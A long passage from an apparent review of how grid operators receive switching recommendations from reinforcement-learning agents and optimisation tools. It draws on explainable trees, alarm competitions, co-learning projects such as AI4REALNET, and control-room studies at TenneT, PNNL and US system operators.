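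The tree explains the agent poorly, though. To find out which inputs each program relied on, Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured the effect. The agent depended mainly on line loadings, above all the loading of line 11, while the tree depended mainly on which busbar each element was attached to. The tree's first test concerns the busbar of a single element. An operator who traced a recommendation through the tree would find a reason based on busbar positions, even though the agent had reached the same recommendation from the loadings. In more than a fifth of the test states, the tree would have recommended something other than the agent's first choice.

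The mismatch disappears if the TSO discards the agent and uses the tree instead, because the path through the tree is then an exact record of how the program reached its choice. Dmitruka and Freivalds favour this use, and they point out that operators also think about switching in terms of which element is on which busbar.

A rule can be easy to read and still be wrong. In one episode it completed, the tree briefly loaded a line above 120% of its limit, which Grid2Op tolerates for a short time. Rules about busbar positions are also likely to fail when the flows change but the topology doesn't. At S, a tree that had learned to pair *a* with *c* would keep doing so after the new solar park made that split inadequate. Dmitruka and Freivalds therefore call for contingency checks and filters on the tree's actions, so the operator would still need the verification that the tree was supposed to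 make easier.

### Alarms from an agent that expects to fail

An agent could also indicate when its proposals are unreliable, so that operators could concentrate their checking on those cases. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition that RTE and its partners based on this idea. It attracted 100 participants and used the 36-substation grid, with an opponent that disconnected about one line a day.

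Besides running the grid, an agent could send an alarm that named one of three areas. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave the imagined operator an "attention budget". Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered at 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent with less than one unit left could not send an alarm.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a collapse. The organisers judged 35 minutes ideal, because an operator would have time to study the problem without having to worry about it too early. If the alarm came *m* minutes before the collapse, it scored:

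100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25) × *F*

*F* was 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. An alarm 25 minutes ahead therefore scored 60 points in the right area and about 40 in the wrong one. An agent that avoided collapse received 100 points, and one whose grid collapsed without a valid alarm lost 200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

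The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 week-long scenarios. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight collapses and the runner-up before four. Many of the missed collapses came soon after the opponent disconnected an important high-voltage line, which left the agents too little time to warn anyone.

The winning agent kept the grid running for about 132 simulated days in total and sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 alarms for five correctly predicted collapses. The other alarms were not necessarily false, since the agent may have escaped real danger after sending them. But an operator who stopped work for every alarm would have seen a collapse follow only a few times, and might well have begun to ignore them. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents "cannot yet be considered trustworthy enough".

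A follow-up experiment suggested that better agents may be harder to predict. Marot and colleagues attached the same simple alarm rule to two programs and ran both on 24 month-long scenarios. Neither program completed any of them. The rule gave a valid warning 14 times for a program that did nothing and 10 times for one that searched for remedies by simulation. Adding simulated outages to the rule raised these figures to 21 and 13. An overload after an outage is a good sign of collapse when the program does nothing, but if the program can relieve some overloads by switching, the alarm has to predict which ones the program will fail to relieve.

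The 2023 competition began requiring agents to send an alert if they expected to be unable to handle the loss of a line in the next hour, which is closer to how operators think about N-1 security. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) describes the company's winning entry, which combined reinforcement learning for switching with an optimiser for redispatch. It won on its alerts, scoring 61.13 against the runner-up's 48.97, although the runner-up did slightly better at running the grid and much better at using renewable energy. Artelys nevertheless wrote that the interface with operators was probably the most crucial work remaining.

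In a February 2026 overview of its software, the research project AI4REALNET (2026) listed failure prediction, uncertainty modelling and an explainability dashboard. The 2026 challenge, however, had no score for alarms. Operating cost made up 80% of the score and the use of low-carbon energy made up 20%.

The alarm competitions tested only agents. The 2021 competition represented the operator as a number that fell by one with each alarm. Alarms also concern the agent's general ability to cope, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the particular split on the screen is safe.

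### Whether a justification changes what operators accept

None of these projects compared how often operators accept an action with and without a justification, so they don't show whether explanations make operators more willing to use unfamiliar switching, though that is plausible. Dmitruka and Freivalds tested their tree only in simulation, and the assistant based on AlphaZero was a demonstration.

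*Grid2Onto* (Amdouni, Khouadjia and colleagues, 2023) describes a knowledge base built for RTE that stores the grid states, problems and actions produced by the simulator. One of its intended uses is to find similar past situations for a recommended action so that the operator can trust it. Experts approved the recommendations in a demonstration, but the project included no test of whether the precedents affected anyone's decision.

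Precedents are also least useful for justifying new actions, because a new action has none. The search for precedents may not be selective, either. An example query in Amdouni and colleagues' paper returns every past overload with a recorded action, whichever line it was on. An operator could mistake a long list of loosely related cases for a track record.

Language models can now write a fluent justification for almost any action. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) includes a language model's diagnosis of a grid with three overloaded lines, the worst at 143.0% of its limit. The diagnosis attributes the overloads to a single transmission corridor with few parallel routes, and names two substations at its edges where rearranging the busbars could help. An operator can check the loadings in seconds, but the advice about substations is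 much harder to check because it gives no flows for any particular split and would fit a bad arrangement as well as a good one.

A true explanation can also mislead. At S, a program could correctly report that *c* is overloaded because the closed coupler lets power from *a* and *b* take the path of lower reactance, and that the split will bring *c* down to 75 MW. An operator who found this convincing might not ask what happens if *a* fails.

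A study of justifications should therefore include unsound proposals and measure how often operators accept them. Suppose operators judge 100 proposals, of which 90 are sound and 10 would break a limit. The figures below are invented.

| | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Unsound share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 54 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 1.8% |
| Persuasive text | 72 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 5.3% |
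| Flows for every outage | 72 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 1.4% |

In a study that counted only acceptance, the text and the flows would look almost equal, at 76 and 73 accepted proposals. But the text would have nearly tripled *p*, while the flows would have reduced it slightly. That difference matters far more than the extra acceptances because a blackout is at stake.

The comparison would also have to record how long operators took, because a justification that takes half an hour to read doesn't lower *k*. A short justification can still include the action's risks. For the split at S, it could state that *c* falls from 90 MW to 75 MW, and also list the two new dangers, *d* at 120% of its limit if *a* fails and *c* at 150% if *b* fails. The TSO's own security software should calculate those figures, since the agent's training simulator may miss the same problems as the agent.

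## The case that operators can learn from agents

Some researchers treat unfamiliarity as temporary, because operators become familiar with a busbar split after using it repeatedly. They think an agent is most useful when it proposes actions that operators have never considered, provided the operators can then learn those actions themselves.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, the white paper for the 2020 L2RPN competition, Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues suggested that agents might find cheap flexibility in the grid that operators overlook. They argued that operators' experience was becoming a less reliable guide because wind and solar generation change power flows so much.

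Kelly and colleagues presented the idea that operators can learn from agents as a possibility to explore. Fabrizio and colleagues call such learning the main advantage of reinforcement learning, but they mostly compared their agents with doing nothing on a simulated 14-substation grid. That comparison can't show whether any of the agents' actions would have been new to an operator, or how an operator would get used to them.

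### RTE's proposal for an assistant

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (December 2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE proposed a program that would make operators' work more efficient "while still developing operator skills". They wanted operators to use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility, more often and in more varied ways. The program's recommendations could come from reinforcement learning, imitation learning or a rule-based system.

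The argument that operators can learn from agents draws on the psychology of fast and slow thinking. An experienced operator recognises a familiar situation and acts almost at once, while a new one requires slow, tiring deliberation. With training and feedback, more situations become familiar. An operator who needs half an hour to reason through a substation split today could learn to recognise it at a glance. However, a confident expert may overlook unusual information that deserves more thought.

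Operators often lack the feedback they would need to learn. Marot and colleagues write that control room operators monitor the consequences of their actions poorly, and suggest that the assistant report how the grid evolved after each action. They also recommend a review after operations, and an assistant that can "gently challenge or guide" its user towards new solutions. For example, if an operator refused a split and paid for redispatch instead, a review could compare the two options using the actual flows.

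### Evidence for and against each option

When a program recommends a single action, the operator can only accept or refuse it. Koster, drawing on work by Tim Miller, warns that people then often ignore the program's explanation or trust it blindly. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the decision to the person. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the person first forms a hypothesis and the program then looks for evidence for and against it.

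In the earlier case of substation S with its new solar park, the usual split leaves *c* overloaded. An agent might propose moving the solar park to the second busbar, an arrangement nobody on shift has used. The table compares both splits against a closed coupler. It leaves out the loss of *c* or *d*, because no arrangement of S is safe if either is lost at this level of demand.

| Arrangement of S | Highest loading now | Highest loading after losing *a* or *b* |
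|---|---|---|
| Coupler closed | 113% | 113% |
| Usual split | 106% | 150% |
| Proposed split | 81% | 120% |

The proposed split is better than the usual one both now and after an outage, and it is the only arrangement with no overload now. But closing the coupler would give a slightly smaller overload after an outage. An operator shown only the recommendation to move the solar park would not have seen that drawback.

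GridOptions, TenneT's optimisation tool, already shows operators the strengths and weaknesses of several plans. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call this evaluative AI but acknowledge that the current version does not directly address learning. They suggest letting operators enter their own switching actions and compare them with the tool's. The tool could also alert operators when it recommends an action they have not seen before, and prompt them to check whether it fits what they know about the grid. Unfamiliar actions would then stay on the list, clearly marked.

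### Three patterns for different amounts of time

In GridOptions, information flows only from the program to the operator. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, want it to flow both ways, so that the operator can set constraints and have the program search again. They held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators thought aloud as they worked, and found that decisions depend heavily on the time available and the certainty of the forecast. Close to real time, the forecast is fairly certain but time is short, while a day ahead the operator has plenty of time but the forecast may be wrong. The researchers therefore designed a separate pattern of interaction for each timescale.

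The real-time pattern begins when equipment fails and the program warns of a severe violation of safety limits. The operator looks at the plans prepared for that outage, then checks them against the loss of a second element, using the latest data. The operator limits the search to one region and less than five minutes to get a quick answer. The program returns a few results with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses one.

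With several hours to spare, the operator can build a plan step by step. The program forecasts an overload later in the day and lists possible strategies. If one substation arrangement appears in most of the good strategies, the operator adds it to the plan and asks for a search at a second substation. After looking at the remaining overloads, the operator may add that second arrangement too and search again. The operator can then take the planned actions one after another as conditions get worse. The program keeps checking the plan against new forecasts and alerts the operator when the plan is no longer enough.

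A day ahead, the operator may not know where the overload will be. In an example by Koster and colleagues, four forecasts all predict congestion, but in different places and with different severity. The operator picks two of them and has the program search for strategies for each one separately. The results differ, so the operator has it test each set of strategies against the other forecast. Some strategies help in both cases, and further searches turn these into a layered plan. Since there is still time to change the plan, the operator waits and watches how well it holds up.

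This last pattern seems the most useful for learning, because testing a strategy against a forecast it was not made for shows the operator when the strategy stops working. The patterns are still designs. Koster developed them with control-room experts and discussed them with the engineers behind GridOptions, but the 2026 paper reports no trial in which operators used them. They are also designed for an optimiser. A reinforcement-learning agent could replace the optimiser if the agent could obey new constraints without retraining, for instance by ignoring every action the operator has ruled out.

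### An exchange about an unfamiliar split

Suppose an operator uses the same-day pattern at S. It is early morning, and the forecast for noon is again 40 MW of solar power and 120 MW of demand at T. The unfamiliar split is at the top of the program's list and brings *c* down to 65 MW, well within its 80 MW limit.

The operator knows that the solar park's switches have no remote control and that the nearest crew is busy. The program has no record of this, so the operator fixes the solar park on the first busbar and asks for another search. This time the program leaves *a* and the solar park where they are and swaps *c* and *d*. Line *c* again carries 65 MW and *d* carries 55 MW.

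The two proposals look different on a switching diagram, but both put the solar park on the same busbar as *d*. The operator may guess that this is why they work, and can test the guess by asking for the flows without solar power. The results show that solar power lowers the load on *c* from 75 MW to 65 MW in the new split, but raises it from 75 MW to 85 MW in the usual one. The operator has now learned that power entering at S relieves *c* if it enters on the busbar that *c* is not on, and can apply this rule beyond this one proposal.

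The forecast could still be wrong. If demand at T reached 140 MW and clouds covered the solar park, *c* would carry 87.5 MW even in the new split. To cover this case, the operator keeps the arrangement at S and asks for a change at another substation. The program proposes splitting T so that *c* and *d* each supply half of its customers, which would put 70 MW on each line. The operator refuses because losing *c* would then cut off half of T's customers. The second layer of the plan is instead 12 MW of redispatch, to be used only if the high demand and the clouds coincide.

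The operator also has to do the switching before demand at T passes about 106 MW. Moving *c* and *d* without interrupting them requires closing the coupler for a while, during which *c* carries three quarters of that demand.

Specialists would also have to check short-circuit currents and stability. If they had never studied this arrangement, the operator might pay for redispatch on the first day and send the split to a review like TenneT's monthly one. The exchange would still be useful, because the operator would go into the review understanding why the split works.

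### Practice away from the control room

Control rooms give operators few chances to practise an unfamiliar action. If a split is useful around noon on ten days a year, and five people take turns at each desk, each of them would use it only about twice a year. That is too seldom to develop the quick recognition that Marot and colleagues hope for, so operators would need to rehearse the split on a simulator.

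Mussi and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think explanations may suit real-time decisions, while exploration may be better for learning. Their position paper divides learning into four stages, which a training session on S could follow. The trainee first runs the usual split and sees *c* overload. The program then prompts the trainee to suggest a cause. The trainee suggests that the solar power is entering on the wrong busbar, and the program gives evidence for and against this. Finally, the trainee tries another arrangement and sees the result immediately.

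Training like this could also ease a shortage of mentors. Picault and Goubet (2026) write in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* that experienced operators have little time to mentor newcomers. They describe an assistant that lets trainees explore how a grid behaves without first mastering every simulation tool. The assistant uses AI agents to run existing simulation software and involves no reinforcement learning.

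Reinforcement learning could supply exercises for operators. An agent goes through thousands of simulated episodes in training, and instructors could select those in which the usual splits failed and an unfamiliar one worked. They would first have to check each case on the TSO's own models, so that operators do not learn habits that work only in the agent's simulator.

### Pressure, overload and dependence

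Operators may not have time to learn from an agent. Marot and colleagues describe an operator who starts watching two areas of the grid at 7:00. The operator can compare three possible remedies for a problem expected around 9:00. Another problem, expected around 8:30, has only one preventive action, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to take it. If that action were an unfamiliar split, the operator would have no time to explore it.

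Koster cites research showing that people under severe time pressure often rely more heavily on an AI system's suggestions. In an emergency, an operator might therefore accept an unfamiliar split without understanding it. A TSO could reduce this risk by letting the program suggest any sound action a day ahead but only rehearsed ones in real time. The list of actions allowed in real time would grow as operators learned new ones.

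Even when there is time, the number of new actions is a problem because an alert for each one would soon become a nuisance. Instructors would have to choose a few that teach something general. The two proposals at S illustrate the same rule, so an operator who understands the rule does not need to memorise both.

A harder objection, raised by Marot and colleagues, is that operators who rely on persuasive recommendations could gradually lose their expertise, with possibly catastrophic results when the system fails. They refer to the "ironies of automation", the idea that automation leaves people with the hardest cases and so requires them to be more skilled. They propose that operators keep training regularly and solving problems by hand.

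Another safeguard is cognitive forcing, in which the person makes an initial decision before seeing the program's advice. At S, the operator would choose a split first, and the program would then comment on it and suggest alternatives. This shows the operator where their reasoning differed from the program's, but it takes longer than reading a recommendation, so it fits training and day-ahead planning better than an emergency.

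Repetition can also make people comfortable with a bad action. Training should therefore include unsound proposals, so that operators get better at refusing them while becoming more willing to accept sound ones.

### What would count as learning

An operator has learned from an agent if they can later, without its help, find a useful switching action they would have missed before, or judge such an action correctly. A rise in accepted proposals is not enough to show this.

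A good test would change the problem slightly, for example by replacing the solar park at S with a large charging battery, which draws 40 MW instead of supplying it. An operator who understood the rule would see that the effect is now reversed and put the battery on the same busbar as *c*, which would then carry 65 MW. If the operator had only memorised the earlier answer, they would put the battery with *d*, and *c* would carry 85 MW.

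Researchers would also need a comparison group that spent the same number of hours on ordinary training. If the share of correct answers rose from 30% to 60% among operators who had used the tool and from 30% to 50% among the others, the tool would account for only 10 of the 30 points. The test should come weeks after the training, since an operator can repeat a solution they saw ten minutes earlier without having learned much.

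Marot and colleagues recognised in 2020 that an evaluation of an assistant should cover what users learn as well as performance and ease of use. They cited a study of another virtual assistant that measured learning with questions and tests at the end of each task. The same method would work for switching, but researchers would also need to test operators later to see whether they retained the knowledge.

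### What AI4REALNET has built and tested

The largest effort to put these ideas into practice in this area is AI4REALNET, a European project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. It covers power grids, railways and air traffic, and its partners include RTE and TenneT. One of its aims is co-learning, in which a person and an AI system exchange feedback and both adapt over time. When the project set out its plans in 2024, Mussi and colleagues found that most existing work on co-learning was theoretical or used programs that did not learn, and that in some experiments a person secretly played the part of the AI.

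The project has since built much of the necessary software. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research-results service, covers the year to September 2025 and describes reinforcement-learning agents for power grids, visual tools for asking "what if" questions, and methods that let people adjust how much the AI does on its own. The most concrete example of co-learning comes from air traffic, where a person and an optimisation program work together to divide airspace.

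The project has assembled a grid platform called AINETUS. Bessa's February 2026 presentation, *AINETUS*, lists a co-learning component among the platform's reinforcement-learning agents. The agents connect to the Grid2Op simulator and to InteractiveAI, an interface that shows risks, past events and suggestions the operator can adopt. The partners planned to combine the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that LF Energy, an open-source foundation, will host the platform, so other TSOs could run their own trials with it.

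AI4REALNET has also prepared a plan for evaluating the software, with 62 indicators, 12 scenarios, and procedures for measuring workload, trust and user experience. According to CORDIS, the human-centred measures also cover co-learning and long-term effects, but its report for that year gives no results from grid operators.

According to CORDIS, the project's publications include a 2025 user-experience evaluation of a decision-support tool for congestion. A good user experience doesn't show that operators have learned from the tool, since an operator can find it easy to use and still be unable to find the same split without it.

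## What working operators have done with switching recommendations

TenneT's operators plan the next day's switching with GridOptions, an optimisation tool. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it in the control room with every operator who uses it. Their study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, is a good place to start because simulations cannot show whether operators reject unfamiliar switching or come to use it.

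To fully test whether operators accept unfamiliar switching actions, researchers would have to show operators actions they have never used, know which of those actions are sound, and record which ones the operators would order. Studies at TenneT and in the United States each did part of this. Their tools used optimisation or a neural network trained without reinforcement learning, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement-learning agents.

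### The eight users of GridOptions

All eight users were senior operators, who handle the difficult overloads at TenneT. In individual sessions, each filled in a questionnaire about trust and did 11 small tasks with the tool. The researchers had a list of the correct steps for each task and noted whether the operator completed it alone, with help or not at all.

Three of the eight came back for another session. They worked through a few broader tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them, then rated the tool's usability and the workload. Viebahn and colleagues picked two of them because they had done very well on the small tasks, and a third with weaker results to see whether skill made a difference.

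| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Similarity between operators' steps | 99.3 | 3 |

Four operators completed every small task unaided. Two needed help only with the substation drawings at the end, and two asked for help more often, but nobody gave up. So senior operators can navigate GridOptions. A task counted as a success if the operator took the listed steps, so the score of 90 doesn't measure whether they chose good topologies or would have ordered the switching.

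The usability score is weaker evidence because it comes from three people, two of whom the researchers had chosen for their skill with GridOptions. Even these three rated how well the tool fits in with their other systems at only 3 to 4 out of 5.

Trust was noticeably lower than usability. The operators had little experience with AI tools and differed on how much they needed to know about the program's workings. They were neutral about relying on it but positive about its potential to support their work. Viebahn and colleagues describe them as a "rather conservative" group with a moderately positive attitude.

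In the recordings, all three operators followed almost the same steps. They looked at the default strategy, found the hours with overloads, and opened a table to see which lines were overloaded and by how much. They then added the tool's alternative strategies to the screen, picked the best one, and checked its line loadings in the same way. Finally, they opened a drawing of the substation to see exactly which switches to move, though they sometimes skipped this step because they already knew the switching actions.

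Those operators were using a recommendation they found familiar, as one would expect when the tool's first deployment used a fixed shortlist that its designers had reviewed with operators. The study doesn't show how the actions became familiar. The operators may have used these splits for years before GridOptions existed, in which case the tool only reminded them of splits they already knew. Or they may have first seen some of them in the tool and learned them through use, which would support the view that operators can learn from such programs. TenneT could find out by checking its switching logs for each listed split before and after the tool was introduced.

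An operator who skips the drawing also risks ordering the wrong action, as the earlier example of substation S shows. With the new solar park in place, the usual split loads line *c* to 106% of its limit, while a split that also moves the solar park to the other busbar loads it to 81%. Both splits involve the same substation and one open coupler, so an operator could choose the strategy with the 81% loading, assume it means the usual split, and overload the line. Viebahn and colleagues saw no such mistake, but it becomes easier to make the more a new action resembles a familiar one.

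The study's biggest gap, which the paper acknowledges, is that the tool never gave a poor recommendation, so it is unknown whether these operators would have noticed one. The German workshops by Donkiewicz and colleagues had the same weakness, because all seven solutions that staff called plausible passed the later flow check. Operators who accept only sound proposals and operators who accept everything would have produced the same results in both studies.

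With only eight users, it would be hard to measure how often operators accept unsound proposals. If each of the eight judged one unsound proposal and all of them refused, the true rate of wrong acceptance could still be as high as 31%, because eight people who each had a 69% chance of refusing would all refuse about one time in twenty. Each operator would have to judge many unsound proposals before TenneT could be confident that operators rarely accept them.

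The setting may also have made the tool look better than it was. Viebahn led the work on GridOptions, and two of the study's five authors were at TenneT, so the operators were rating their colleagues' software. The sessions were calm, and Viebahn and colleagues say that a high workload or more stress might have changed the results.

### How operators treat suggestions during a shift

Koster's observations at TenneT include real overloads and other parts of the job that a set task leaves out. Koster spent the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next in the control room for the 150 and 110 kV grid, watched eight operators, and spoke with four of them, two senior and two regular. At least two of the operators Koster watched were therefore not among the eight users of GridOptions, who were all senior.

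Under control-room rules, Koster could not film, photograph or record the operators, and asked questions only between urgent tasks. The handwritten notes cover about one working day and do not include a count of how many suggestions operators accepted. Viebahn was also the company mentor for the thesis. Still, the notes describe one overload in enough detail to show how an operator decides.

The operator first saw the loading on one connection rise to 110%. He decided to wait, but looked over the map for nearby equipment that could provide relief. The forecast showed no overload there. When the loading reached 120% and the alarms went off, he worked out two ways to reroute the power and entered each into a contingency study. Neither relieved the overload enough.

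Redispatch would have taken too long, and forcing a power plant to shut down seemed too risky. The operator went back to the map and found a section of the grid that he could isolate. A further study confirmed that this would clear the overload, but the grid would no longer be N-1 secure. He accepted the compromise, wrote out the switching sequence, and passed it to a colleague to carry out.

That gave the operator time for redispatch. He had to remove a 50 MW surplus, and when one producer could not provide enough relief, he added another. Meanwhile, he looked for the cause and found a plant that had declared an output of 0 MW but was producing 70 MW.

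In this case an experienced operator tested two of his own rerouting ideas and rejected both. A program's recommendation would have had to pass the same study, so a refusal at that point would be weak evidence of prejudice against computers or unfamiliar splits. To find such a prejudice, researchers would have to compare how often operators drop a program's ideas with how often they drop their own.

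He chose a familiar remedy, described in Koster's notes as "quick and dirty", that left part of the grid less secure. An unfamiliar split might have worked better, but nobody checked. TenneT could still do so by loading the grid's state at that moment into a search program and looking for a topology that cleared the overload and kept N-1 security. If searches like this regularly found such topologies, that would be much stronger evidence against relying on habit than any questionnaire.

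GridOptions plays no part in Koster's account of the event. It takes its data from the same forecasting software that predicted no output from the plant, so it would have found no overload to solve. A reinforcement-learning agent that reads live measurements would not have had this problem, but its proposal would have arrived when the operator had the least attention to spare. Koster saw operators under pressure focus on less information, sometimes only the bar charts of line loading on the central screen, and concluded that extra information about longer-term issues hinders them at such times.

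In quieter periods the operators cross-checked nearly everything. New forecasts arrived only every one to three hours, often differed from live measurements, and did not include the causes of the problems they predicted. Operators therefore compared them with the weather, maintenance schedules, market prices and measurements from the grid. They likewise compared the options from GridOptions with their own judgement. According to Koster, they check both the system's output and their own choice before deciding, because they bear the responsibility.

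It is hard to infer much from a recommendation that an operator leaves unused. Operators look at price forecasts because producers tend to cut their output when they would have to pay to generate. If an operator expects an overload to disappear for that reason, the sensible response to a sound switching proposal is to do nothing, which a log would record as a refusal.

An unfamiliar action also has to make sense to more than one person. In the observed case, the senior operator chose the switching and a colleague carried it out. A senior operator may understand a new split well after exploring it for an hour, but the colleague who receives the sequence by phone has never seen it. Only senior operators use GridOptions, and training them alone would leave their colleagues unfamiliar with the new actions.

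Koster's proposed dashboard builds on the habit of cross-checking. Operators could set any arrangement as the baseline, such as one they trust, and see how far a new one departs from it. They could also keep several plans on the screen and watch how each holds up as the forecast changes. In one of Koster's illustrations, two simple plans both solve an expected overload at first, but one quickly stops working as conditions shift.

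With such a display, an operator could monitor an unfamiliar split for days without ordering it, building up the track record that new actions lack. The dashboard is still a mock-up, though. The experts contributed to the interaction patterns behind it, but their input doesn't show that operators would order a new action after monitoring it.

### A recommender whose advice departed from normal practice

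Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States came closer to showing how an expert reacts to unusual advice. They tested a prototype called ACAT, which recommends how to respond to a contingency, meaning an outage that would push the grid outside its limits. ACAT uses a neural network and a separate algorithm for finding corrective actions. It does not use reinforcement learning.

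The PNNL team trained the network on many simulated grid states and the violations in them. ACAT compares each new problem with states known to be stable and works out a series of steps from the unsafe state to a safe one. The network then checks whether those steps would cause further violations. The result appears as text on a large monitor, for instance an instruction to redistribute generation or cut off some demand.

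*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a study with one participant, who was not a working operator. It describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control-room operation. He trained for a day in a replica control room, then solved seven problems on a simulated 118-substation grid, with and without ACAT. He never saw the same problem twice in one day.

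ACAT recommended cutting off customers too often, an obvious departure from normal practice. Operators do this only as a last resort, and the engineer solved every problem without it. ACAT also never suggested line switching or starting an idle power plant, both of which are common remedies. The study contains no unfamiliar topological actions, so it is evidence only about unfamiliar advice in general.

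The engineer ignored the tool in many trials. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that interpreting the advice took him more time than solving the problem without it. One simple reason was that ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation.

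After each trial he rated his trust on a scale from 1 to 5. In five of the seven problems he trusted ACAT less than the written operating procedures on every aspect of trust, with averages of 1.7 to 2.3 for ACAT and 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. His ratings of the tool's reliability and competence fell quickly over the first few trials and then settled. He said he hadn't seen enough of ACAT to know how reliable it was.

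His low trust did not always match the results. The table covers five of the problems and leaves out two easy ones, one of which he solved from memory. Intervention size is a penalty that rises with each switch and each change in generation, so a lower number means a smaller disturbance to the grid.

| Problem | Seen first | Minutes without ACAT | Minutes with ACAT | Intervention without ACAT | Intervention with ACAT |
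|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer lost, local overload | Without | 7.8 | 15.3 | 369 | 182 |
| Line lost, several overloads | With | 7.0 | 10.5 | 568 | 491 |
| Line lost, risk of voltage collapse | With | 10.1 | 12.0 | 448 | 592 |
| Transformer lost, voltage collapse | With | 4.8 | 2.5 | 203 | 370 |
| Line lost, risk of blackout | With | 9.3 | 12.4 | 565 | 876 |

In the first row, the engineer had already solved the problem without help, so he should have been faster with ACAT. Instead he took almost twice as long, because he ran extra checks on its recommendation, but his intervention was about half as large. The advice seems to have been useful even though he did not trust it. In three of the other four problems, the slower time with ACAT may only reflect the order of the trials, since he saw the version with ACAT first. In three problems the intervention was larger with ACAT, so the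 tool gave no consistent benefit.

The engineer's judgement was also fallible. In the voltage-collapse problem, he found a complete solution in the practice version of the simulator while ACAT was available. He then decided that one step, switching a reactor (a device that lowers local voltage), was unnecessary and applied the solution without it to the simulated live grid. He was highly confident that it would work, but some violations remained. One mistake by one person on an unfamiliar grid is weak evidence, but experience can evidently lead someone to leave out a necessary step.

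ACAT's advice was unusual, partly unsound and awkward to read, so we can't tell from the study which of these kept operators from using it. A tool that cuts off customers needlessly deserves low trust. Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that more transparency may not be enough to build trust and that developers should also improve the tool's performance. This caution applies to justifying novel actions to operators, since a better explanation would not have fixed ACAT's unsound advice.

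### When engineers judge a proposal before operators do

American grid companies have reviewed some proposals for unusual switching through a formal process, so the approvals can be counted. The largest source of these counts is the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which does a TSO's job across much of the central United States. In mid-2023, MISO announced a procedure that lets power companies and others in its market ask it to reconfigure the grid to relieve expensive bottlenecks. Its own analysts can also propose changes.

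Brattle's *Topology Optimization Case Studies* (2024) reports that MISO received 16 requests between June 2023 and March 2024 and approved 6 of them. These approvals don't measure what operators accept, because an operator on shift would have only minutes to decide. MISO expected each evaluation to take 15 business days on average, which gives engineers time to run studies.

According to *Transmission Topology Optimization*, an overview by the American electricity research institute EPRI, MISO analyses both the technical and economic effects of a request. A safe reconfiguration can therefore be rejected because it saves too little money. Brattle's figures don't show why the other ten requests had not been approved, or whether some were still pending.

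EPRI explains that MISO puts an approved reconfiguration into effect only if conditions on the day allow operators to switch safely, so a storm or a line out for repair may prevent its use. Learning what operators did would require data on how often each of the six reconfigurations was available, how often it would have helped, and how often operators ordered it.

MISO already does a lot of switching, so the approval rate can't show a general dislike of it. Alliant Energy (2023), a utility that ran a pilot with the optimisation company NewGrid, says that reconfigurations happen every day across MISO to keep the grid reliable. MISO has operating guides for them. In 2023, outsiders gained a formal route to propose switching that would save money. A request could become familiar in the same way as the existing guides, but engineers would have to approve it first.

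The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), MISO's neighbour to the west and south, has used a software-generated proposal on its grid. In 2022 one of SPP's worst bottlenecks was a transformer that supplied a large metropolitan area. It could overload when demand was high, especially if there was also a fair amount of wind, and few generators could relieve it. That summer SPP implemented a reconfiguration that NewGrid had found, which cut the flow through the transformer by about 20%.

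SPP used it when redispatch could not relieve the transformer overload. This fits the earlier inequality, where a split's benefit was the redispatch cost it saved. When redispatch has run out, the alternative is a continuing overload, so switching has a much larger benefit and it becomes worth checking a new action. A TSO that wants operators to try unfamiliar splits might have most success with problems that have no good familiar remedy.

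The SPP case is one success chosen for a collection of case studies, so it cannot show how many other proposals SPP turned down. Brattle also has a stake in the subject because it has done topology-optimisation work itself, including a study for National Grid in Britain. The account does not cover how the operators on shift regarded the new arrangement or whether they already knew of it.

### What TSOs say about their operators

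In Britain, NESO completed a feasibility study of topology optimisation in 2025, but no operator tried out a tool in it. The study ran from June to October and cost £300,000, according to NESO. Its team interviewed six vendors and nine TSOs and read the published research, so the findings about operators are based on what companies say about their staff.

NESO also writes that, "contrary to assumptions", operators are not apprehensive about AI-based tools that help them with their tasks. The report does not give the number of operators or describe a test behind this claim, and companies developing such tools have reason to be optimistic. Still, the claim is consistent with the moderately positive attitude of the eight operators at TenneT.

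The same report found a wide gap in usability. Developers have mostly designed their displays for the engineers who support the control room, and most tools need a support team to run the simulations and advise the operators. Many operators would therefore receive a program's proposal as advice from a colleague who has already looked at it. If they accept it, they may be trusting the colleague more than the program. To measure acceptance of the program itself, researchers would have to keep that colleague out of the room, or at least record what the colleague said.

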